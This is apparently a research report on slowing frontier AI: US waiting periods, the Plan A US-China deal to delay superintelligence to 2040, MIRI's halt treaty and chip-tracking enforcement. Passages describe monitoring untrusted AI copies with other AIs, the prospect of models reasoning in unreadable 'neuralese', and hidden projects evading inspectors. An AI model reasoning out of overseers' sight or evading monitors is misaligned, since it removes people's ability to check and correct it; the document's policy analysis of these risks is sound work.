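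How well this reply works depends on the policy. If American labs hold back a finished model for six months but continue their research, Chinese labs lose six months of fresh material to copy, while the Americans lose little except sales. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to preserve the true gap or even widen it, although the pace of American research wouldn't change. Limits on research compute, by contrast, would use up part of the lead. A waiting period could even let Chinese labs start copying a model before its developer's own researchers can use it, if the developer sells it to the public in the meantime.

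The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a complete American halt. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of up to five months, well within that year. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would delay American labs by about a year, which is longer than their present lead. China would overtake them if it kept its present speed, but it might not if its labs had weaker models to copy. The waiting period would therefore be safer than the cap for the United States to adopt on its own. A delay of several years would be much longer than the lead, which is why Lifland thinks that an international agreement will probably be necessary and that Amodei relies too much on domestic rules.

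Even a safe lead may not persuade the government to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that, in practice, a larger lead always seems better. Evidence that Chinese models are behind doesn't reassure people, because they then worry about China's other supposed advantages.

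### Who should set the pace

Some critics' objections to the proposals have little to do with China. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares the proposals to an agreement among the largest American companies to raise their rivals' costs, because Anthropic volunteers for a costly rule and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. The newspaper also complains that Amodei never explains why a group of AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

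The charge applies more to embedded evaluators than to waiting periods. Every company would bear the cost of evaluators, and it would burden small companies more. A waiting period would most hurt whichever lab has the best model, because that lab would gain the most from using its model immediately. In late 2026, that lab was probably Anthropic or OpenAI.

Slowing down also harms people who could have benefited from better AI. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI can cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as he believes, many people would die because of even a few months' delay. Whether the delay is worth it depends mainly on how much danger it removes, and estimates of that differ far more than estimates of how long the delay would be.

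Other critics want stronger limits, or want someone else to set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the company winning the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If that failed, he would want the United States to continue the research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

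Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, but Trump could still veto a bill limiting AI research. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait assumes that the rule is already in force that month. In August, members of Lifland's group put their median dates for the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. By their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, they all expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the November forecasts are right, a law that took effect at the end of 2027 might come too late to delay that milestone, in which case it could delay only the later stages of takeoff.

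## Plan A: a US-China agreement to put off superintelligence until 2040

The measures proposed for American labs would gain about a year at most, and China could use a longer slowdown to take the lead. An agreement between the two countries could allow a much longer delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

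AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it assumes the US government makes only good decisions while every other government behaves realistically, which includes trying to thwart the Americans. A deal could therefore delay superintelligence by roughly ten years if American politics went unusually well.

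### What would arrive late

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and temporarily stop AI development |
| 2030 | Monitoring is ready, and development resumes under a shared limit on capability |
| 2033 | AI has made the United States rich enough to pay each citizen $25,000 a year |
| About 2035 | AI outperforms the best human experts, and both countries pause |
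| 2040 | The pause ends, and superintelligence follows |

The agreement delays superintelligence by ten years, but transformative AI by perhaps only three or four. During the 2030s, AI takes over most white-collar jobs, and the world economy grows about 200-fold in the scenario's economic model. That is a bigger change than the industrial revolution, and much of it has happened by the middle of the decade.

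Plan A delays top-expert-dominating AI by five or six years, to 2035. In a race, it would have arrived in 2029 or 2030, shortly before superintelligence. So about half of the ten-year delay to superintelligence comes from slower progress up to 2035, and the other half comes from the pause that follows.

### Slower progress until 2035

The deal bans rapid automated AI research, so that progress continues at "a more historic pace", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek still train new models and sell access to them. But the two governments set a ceiling on how capable the models may be, and they raise it at the same time and by the same amount.

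Companies also have to publish what they do in their largest training data centres, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. This gives them less reason to pay for research into better methods, because they can't keep the results from competitors. They can still keep the finished models secret, and data centres that serve customers stay private.

Publication by itself probably wouldn't slow research much. Academics publish everything and still compete to make discoveries, and AI companies used to let their staff publish because it helped attract good researchers. Romeo Dean, another author, found this argument compelling when an interviewer put it to him. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, he agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

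The supply of chips keeps growing under the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a rule that lets production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. The world had about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the scenario authors' growth rates for the stock of chips, which imply about a hundredfold increase from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

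Plan A favours progress through more chips over progress through better methods, because governments can find, inspect and if necessary destroy a data centre, but they can't take back a published method. More chips also let companies run large models that reason in readable words. Better methods might produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read.

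By the authors' growth rates, the world has about a thousand times as many chips in 2035 as in 2030. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a thousandfold increase in training compute makes the time horizon about 22 times as long, even if methods don't improve at all:

1,000^0.45 ≈ 22

That is four and a half doublings in five years, or one every 13 months. AI would still improve, but about half as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025.

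The slowdown before 2035 therefore comes entirely from slowing improvements in methods, because growth in chips speeds AI up. If AI needed a thousandfold increase in effective compute to reach the level at which the governments pause, chips alone would provide it by 2035. If methods also improved threefold a year, close to their historical rate, AI would reach that level by mid-2032, and if they improved tenfold a year, by late 2031.

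Regulators might well fail to slow progress in methods that much. One commenter on LessWrong imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model smoother to use. In this scenario, American regulators have 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to handle. By the time they suspect that the technique also makes models more capable and harder to trust, European and American companies have copied it. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

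Faster progress wouldn't necessarily bring superintelligence forward. If AI reached the level of top experts in 2032, the governments could still pause until 2040, but the pause would have to last eight years instead of five.

### The pause from 2035 to 2040

During the pause, companies run up to billions of copies of AI models that are about as capable as the best human experts. Many of these copies work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The companies don't have to trust the models completely, because the models run in guarded data centres and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

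The governments end the pause when they are very confident that their AI is aligned. They give it control of the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that superintelligence follows so soon after this handover only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the aligned AIs needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should let them have that time.

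The second half of the delay depends on when people solve alignment, which no model of chips and research can predict. The authors chose about a decade mainly because they doubt a deal would last much longer. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, a hidden project might eventually succeed, and better chips and methods would let more and more people train dangerous AI. Alexander adds that AI could help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, so at some point waiting would become more dangerous than going ahead.

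### A hidden project

Either country might sign the deal and secretly continue developing superintelligence. Plan A tries to prevent this by tracking chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in buildings that are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others.

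Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, give a figure of about 99%. Each government would then move its chips to data centres that the other's auditors can visit. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

In one branch of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s and uses them for a secret project, which reaches top-expert-dominating AI in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do what a race would have done in about one, especially when everyone else has to publish their methods. The group replied that the secret project has far too few chips. About 100 million H100-equivalents were being used for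 AI research before the deal, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

The formula for a cut in research compute supports this reply. With the middle values used earlier, a 200-fold cut slows research about 53-fold:

200^0.75 ≈ 53

Research that would otherwise take one more year would then take about 50 years. The authors' figure is much shorter, at roughly 15 years, so it already allows for the project benefiting from published methods.

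Even so, the hidden project would finish only three or four years after 2040, so it could win if alignment took five years longer than planned. The authors expect AI to invent better ways of checking by then, including reliable lie detectors. One author puts the chance of getting them during such a pause at about two-thirds. The authors also think spies would probably find a project of this size even without lie detectors.

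### A better method on modest hardware

The chip limits would be of little use if someone discovered how to build superintelligence on a few ordinary computers. A commenter on LessWrong thinks researchers will probably find such a method if they can keep sharing their ideas, and that Plan A makes this more likely by requiring publication. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearance learn about advanced methods, much as the US government has restricted knowledge about nuclear weapons and military radar.

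One author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, but was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to impose them. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

The evidence so far suggests that such discoveries are rare. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to methods that work best on large computers. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that people have always been free to look for radically better designs that need little compute, and have seldom found any. Spreading training over many small machines hasn't helped much either. The largest such run used about 0.1% as much compute as a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not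 A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

But this record comes from a period when people did the research. Under Plan A, billions of AIs as good as the best human researchers would spend years studying how AI works. They would work on alignment, but Plan A accepts that this research will probably also improve AI methods. A breakthrough could therefore be much more likely in the late 2030s than it has been so far, and under the publication rule everyone would soon know about it.

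### Limiting chips instead of methods

Forethought's main objection is to the growing stock of chips, which it compares to dry tinder. Ten times as much compute is estimated to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and could take less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

The second figure is probably too extreme. As a reply to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong points out, some steps take the same time however many chips a company has. If a lab has to wait a week for an experiment's result, a thousand times as many chips won't shorten the wait. But an explosion that took a month instead of a year would still be very dangerous.

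Plan A relies on deterrence to solve this problem. American companies would put nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. Each government could then destroy the other country's chips if that country cheated. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return.

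Forethought therefore leans toward starting with the opposite approach. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better methods. If this turned out badly, they could still allow more chips later, whereas changing course under Plan A would require destroying data centres worth trillions of dollars. Forethought isn't sure that its alternative is safer, because hidden projects can steal methods more easily than chips and because AI might start to reason in ways people can't read.

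A similar proposal, "Plan A*", came from a staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who had worked on Plan A for many months. It would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on methods continue. Its proponent thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought would also control how fast methods improve, but Plan A* relies on the chip shortage to slow that improvement.

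Whether a delay of 15 to 30 years is realistic depends on when the limit starts. By Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a freeze on chips could plausibly gain that much time if AI still needs three or four doublings of its time horizon when the freeze begins.

But the deal in Plan A comes when a race would reach superintelligence within about a year. A freeze would then do little, because the labs would already have nearly all the chips they needed. To stretch one year of research to between 15 and 30, governments would have to reduce research compute much further. The formula for a cut in compute gives the size of the reduction:

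15^(4/3) ≈ 37 and 30^(4/3) ≈ 93

Labs would have to give up 97% to 99% of their research chips. Governments could achieve this by closing data centres or reserving the chips for customers, but a rule against new chips wouldn't be enough.

Chip limits would be easier to enforce than rules about research, because inspectors can count chips and visit factories. But the limits would also make hidden chips more valuable. One Plan A author pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little advantage when everyone else has billions. If hardly anyone else had chips, the same project might give its owner a real lead. Another participant in the discussion still counted Plan A* among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

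A more drastic version would dismantle the chip factories and their equipment, which makes sense mainly as part of a complete halt.

### Whether the two governments would agree

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario leaves the hardest part of the agreement unsettled. The treaty lets each country see what the other is doing, but the leaders still have to decide which methods to ban. In one episode, regulators disagree about a new training technique, and the US president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. If they didn't agree, companies could presumably keep using it.

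The United States would also give up much of its lead. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, calls full publication "a very tall order" because it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and help China catch up. The employee expects governments to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors. Regulators would then learn less about new methods and might find it harder to slow their development.

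China's leaders have a clearer reason to sign, since they are behind and the deal would give them a tie. But one reader of the announcement objected that Plan A treats China as a single person. Xi and his colleagues might prefer a poorer country that they control to a very rich one in which citizens depend on them less. Someone replied that these leaders would risk losing all their power if the United States built superintelligence first. This argument works only if they believe that superintelligence is possible and near, and the person who made it conceded that neither government currently acts as if it believes this.

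American voters could also push their government toward a simpler plan. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement expects politicians to compete over who is toughest on AI companies, and thinks the government might take the companies over. A takeover wouldn't rule out a deal with China. The deal would also have to survive elections and opposition from investors, who would probably sell AI shares as soon as the governments announced the first shutdown.

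The authors put the probability of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Dean, who posts on LessWrong as romeo, once gave about 5% to this kind of international slowdown, but later wrote that he had moved much closer to another forecaster's view. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since the plan came out, according to Lawfare's announcement of an interview with him. The announcement doesn't give the new figure.

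If the chance of a deal is 5% to 20% and a deal would delay superintelligence by ten years, that possibility makes the average arrival date six months to two years later. It has less effect on the most likely date, because the chance of no deal is at least 80%.

The larger problem may be that the deal comes too late. The group's forecasts have moved earlier since it published the plan. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to automate AI research in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Superintelligence could therefore exist before negotiations begin in 2029. The governments might have to make the deal in 2027 instead, while Donald Trump is still president and probably before the monitoring equipment is ready. They could stop AI development first and build the equipment during the shutdown, but each would then have to trust the other for a year or more with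 much weaker checks.

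## A halt meant to last decades: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

Plan A would slow AI down but still let it overtake the best human experts by about 2035. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wants governments to stop AI development much earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable general AI for "potentially decades". Its limits on chips and training would probably delay transformative AI by several years on their own. To delay it by decades, governments would also have to stop people from finding better methods, which is much harder to check.

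### The limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the treaty and press every other country to join. The costs in the table are rough. The training costs assume that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their top speed.

| Activity | Rule | Cost of reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | $1.4 million |
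| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | $140,000 |
| Smaller training runs above 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | $14,000 |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities | $500,000 to buy the chips |

These limits are far below what leading labs use. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times the computing power allowed for a new model, and even DeepSeek-V3, from a company short of chips, used three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, so chatbots and coding tools would not disappear, but nobody could build much better ones.

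The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who wanted to break the training limit in a reasonable time would need a larger cluster. Countries would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would check that the chips only run existing models. One way to prevent training is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than serving customers does.

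Chip factories could stay open if inspectors tracked everything they made. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. Large data centres would be easy to find, as under Plan A, but Scher was less sure about small clusters.

If a country suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty council's approval. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the council votes to stop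 it. Unless negotiators changed the consensus rule, the two rivals would have to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites.

The treaty also covers countries that break the rules or never sign. Other governments would start with sanctions, but could sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

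### When the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously.

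They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but might not be enough. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Biological enhancement would take well over a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, wait for the enhanced people to grow up if it only worked on embryos, and then wait for them to do the research.

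"Decades" is therefore an estimate of how much time the world may need, not a forecast of how long the treaty would hold. Scher and colleagues say the treaty's success is hard to predict. A country outside it might build superintelligence, or a member government might cheat. They expect narrower agreements to fail quickly. In their view, an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

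### How better methods wear down a fixed limit

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can do more with the same number of operations. Suppose that a dangerous system would need a thousand times as much compute as the treaty allows, using the methods known when the treaty begins. The limit stops working once methods have become a thousand times as efficient:

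years = log 1,000 ÷ log (yearly improvement in methods)

The sixfold and 3.5-fold rates in the table are estimates of past progress given in earlier sections. The slower rates and the size of both gaps are only illustrations.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Years to close a hundredfold gap | Years lost to one breakthrough as large as the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
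| 6-fold | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 1.2-fold | 38 | 25 | 11 |

How long the gap takes to close depends much more on the rate of improvement than on the gap's exact size. With sixfold improvement each year, a millionfold gap would close in under eight years, while with 1.2-fold improvement, a hundredfold gap would take about 25 years. The gap may now be closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations and some forecasters expect models not much larger to automate AI research.

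The last column uses an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. During a long halt, one such discovery would shorten the remaining time by 11 years, possibly without warning.

Methods would probably not keep improving sixfold a year under the limit, even if research stayed legal, because researchers could no longer run large experiments. Barnett (2025), who co-wrote the treaty, listed 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half of the improvements would have been possible on eight H100s. That half may account for less than half of the progress, because Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past efficiency gains to methods that work best at large scale. If methods improved between 1.6-fold and 3.5-fold a year under the limit, they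 would close a thousandfold gap in roughly five to fifteen years.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. Within about five years, the rule would have to cover good gaming computers. Nobody knows whether governments could monitor those, and Scher and colleagues don't want them to try. The paper therefore proposes restricting research into better methods, though it calls this "normally a bad idea".

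### The ban on research

The treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also forbid research on better AI chips, because efficient chips are easier to hide, and on ways to spread training over many small clusters. Researchers could still work on specialised AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. An international office would decide which research to forbid and could change the rules if researchers found a promising approach outside today's machine learning.

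To check compliance, officials from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Anyone who reported a secret project could get asylum abroad. Inspectors could also detect banned research by examining permitted training runs. Runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, so finding a new and better method in one would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

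Few people would need close attention. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. Most of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would probably obey the law, and few could continue the work on their own if universities and companies stopped paying for it.

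Scher nevertheless called this part of the plan one of its weak points and described the list of checks as a "kitchen sink approach". A small team using ordinary computers could be almost impossible to find, especially if its own government hid it.

The checks also rely on people doing the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models could not yet contribute much to developing superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. If governments signed the same treaty now, a secret project could use existing models as researchers without breaking any limit on training. Either inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much more intrusive, or governments would have to withdraw the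 most capable models from use.

The draft is therefore weaker than it was a year ago. It is also meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project's members now expect in 2027.

### Plan S and *A Narrow Path*

The AI Futures Project published Plan S, a short alternative to Plan A in which governments shut down advanced AI development completely. It aims to gain more than 25 years. One author has said Plan S might be better than Plan A. The main argument for Plan A is that a shutdown would probably collapse eventually, perhaps leaving the world no better prepared.

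A reader of the scenario suggested a way to make Plan S last longer. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print the circuits, then disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The reader thought that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years. Scher and colleagues give a similar figure, a decade or more, but chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI.

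One of Plan A's authors replied with an imagined example in which a secret project makes its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040, an improvement of 26% to 58% a year. At those rates, the project would take 15 to 30 years to close a thousandfold gap. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the slowest rate in the table is optimistic even when almost nobody has chips. The same reader thought AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, the project would also need a secret supply of new ones.

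*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan published in 2024, proposes laws and institutions that should prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. It would ban the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems and limit how capable any general system could become. International institutions would then keep the restrictions from collapsing while scientists worked out how to build transformative AI that people could control.

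A fixed term is easier to explain to voters than the treaty's conditions for ending. But governments might treat the date as a deadline, and alignment research might not be finished by then. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* and the 25 in Plan S are goals, like the treaty's decades, not calculations of how long the restrictions would work.

### How long other technologies stayed restricted

Human cloning is probably the best example of a restriction that has lasted. In 1997, scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, and nearly 30 years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. The science kept advancing, and researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018. There was no strong treaty, only a non-binding United Nations declaration.

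The restriction on human cloning lasted mainly because few people wanted to break it. Cloning would endanger the child and the mother, most people find it repugnant, and nearly all infertile couples have better options. A country that allowed it would gain no military or economic advantage. AI companies, by contrast, have more than a billion users, and governments see the technology as a source of power.

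Nuclear power matters more to the economy, and some countries have held it back for decades. The American regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against the technology, and new plants became very expensive. Utilities could burn coal and gas instead, so they lost little by not building reactors. But France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China has built dozens. Like a delay to a single lab, these national delays did not stop others from using or improving the technology.

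Arms control is closer to what MIRI proposes, because it restricts things that governments want. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Their treaty also had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and now has 191 members. It recognises five nuclear powers, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

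Limiting nuclear weapons to a few countries is usually considered a success, since many more could have built them. The same result would be a failure for a halt on AI, because the delay ends when the first project succeeds. Inspectors also have an easier job with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and no discovery has removed that need, so a state that learns how to design one still has to obtain the material. AI projects similarly need chips today, but better methods reduce the number required.

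The precedents for restricting research are less encouraging. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique behind modern genetic engineering. They agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year and soon resumed most of the work, because it was useful and they thought they could do it safely. The US government treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996, then relaxed its controls as businesses needed encryption.

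The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s, then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme for many years. The convention had no effective way to check compliance. MIRI's treaty has many more checks, but a small AI team would be easier to hide than a network of biological laboratories.

Scher also compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Countries phased them out under the Montreal Protocol, but the CFC market was then worth only about $10 billion. OpenAI alone expected to spend five times as much on computing in 2026. The chemical companies could also sell substitutes, while the proposed treaty would prevent AI companies from developing the products their investors are paying for.

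None of these cases combines a long halt, a very valuable technology and no important violations, and Scher and colleagues don't claim that one does. They use precedents to show that governments have accepted individual measures such as inspections, chip-style export controls and secrecy laws, and they warn that a feasible measure may not be effective.

### Whether governments could police research

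Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, supports preparing to restrain AI but doubts that a halt could last decades. He thinks a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, perhaps considerably longer. But he calls the difficulty of restricting research a "potentially fatal" barrier to a halt of several decades.

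His calculation starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. If everyone else stopped, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute could reach the leader's level in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. As he says, efficiency would probably improve more slowly than that during a halt, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips. AI systems that do research could speed it up.

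Carlsmith is more hopeful about bans within one country. A government that seriously wants to stop its citizens can usually deter most of them, and many governments already restrict research on chemical and biological weapons. A government that secretly wants the research to continue is a harder problem. If neither the United States nor China can tell whether the other is working on better methods, each has a reason to do the same work in secret.

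Defenders of the treaty can reply that a secret programme would be slow, because it would have few chips and, unlike the hidden project in Plan A, could not borrow methods that companies were required to publish. This is a good reason to expect a research ban to reduce progress well below its historical rate. It is not enough to expect progress of only 1.2-fold a year for 38 years, because several governments would have to resist the temptation to break the ban through changes of leadership and international crises.

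Better enforcement would also bring dangers. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary", even if AI helped protect people's privacy. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could misuse the system. They argue that the alternative is worse, because on the present course between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which could give them more power than any government in history.

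### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign the treaty. President Trump has rejected even the milder slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed. The researchers therefore describe six stages, which begin with a joint declaration and information about data centres. Talks on a ban come only in the third stage. This plan resembles past arms control more than an immediate halt does, but arms control took decades and, according to the forecasts, perhaps a year remains.

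But racing may not be inevitable. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if both go slowly. The country is better off racing if its rival races, but if the rival goes slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country could have good reason to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so.

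This requires both governments to believe numbers of that kind. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would race regardless of what the rival did. Carlsmith thinks political will could change quickly once AI begins to disrupt people's lives, and compares the effort with the mobilisation for the Second World War. But a government that changed its mind in a crisis could later reverse its decision, and a halt of several decades would have to survive many US elections.

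### The cost of waiting for decades

A halt would also delay any good that superintelligence could do. However, the treaty allows specialised AI, so medical research would still benefit from some new systems.

Carlsmith suggests a simple way to weigh the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he estimates a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by enough. The threshold is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks early safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, concludes that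 a delay of a few years is usually the most they should want.

Over 30 years, the same figures add up to about 3% for civilisation and 22% for individuals. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so by its own estimate a 30-year halt would be well worthwhile. But Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to justify the treaty. Removing that whole risk would justify a 30-year halt if future generations count fully, but a wait of only about 13 years if only people alive today count.

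## What happens when a limit ends or is broken

MIRI's treaty could collapse after five years, and a one-year pause would end on schedule. Either way, labs would probably resume with more chips than they had when they stopped, and perhaps with better ideas about how to use them, so they could recover part of the lost time. A one-year pause might delay transformative AI by a full year or by only a few months, depending on how many chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime and on the rules that apply afterwards.

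### When labs can catch up

*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, gives two conditions under which a limit on training compute would lead to rapid progress later. The limit must end suddenly or labs must find a way around it, and labs must be able to recover the progress they missed. If the limit holds permanently, nobody can use the overhang that has built up, and if governments lift the limit gradually, labs can use the overhang only gradually.

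A limit could end suddenly if the law expired without a replacement, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it out of alarm at a rival's progress.

AI Impacts expects labs to recover some of the lost progress but not all of it. It doesn't know how much they would recover, and it doubts that there is a good historical comparison.

Having the chips for GPT-4 early would have brought only part of the progress early, because training methods also had to improve. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out in 2020. If methods improved threefold a year, those of 2018 were about a ninth as efficient as GPT-3's. A model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would therefore have been like GPT-3 with eight times the compute, which is well short of GPT-4.

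Labs also learn from each model they build. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had already done one of 10²⁷. Better models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data, and they speed up research. A lab that pauses for a year misses a year of these benefits, so AI Impacts considers a full recovery unlikely.

How much missed progress a lab can recover after a pause also affects the risk of pausing alone. A lab that could recover most of that progress could also regain most of its lead. So it is hard to argue both that a pause is useless because labs will catch up and that a lab that pauses will fall permanently behind.

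### Chips, money and methods

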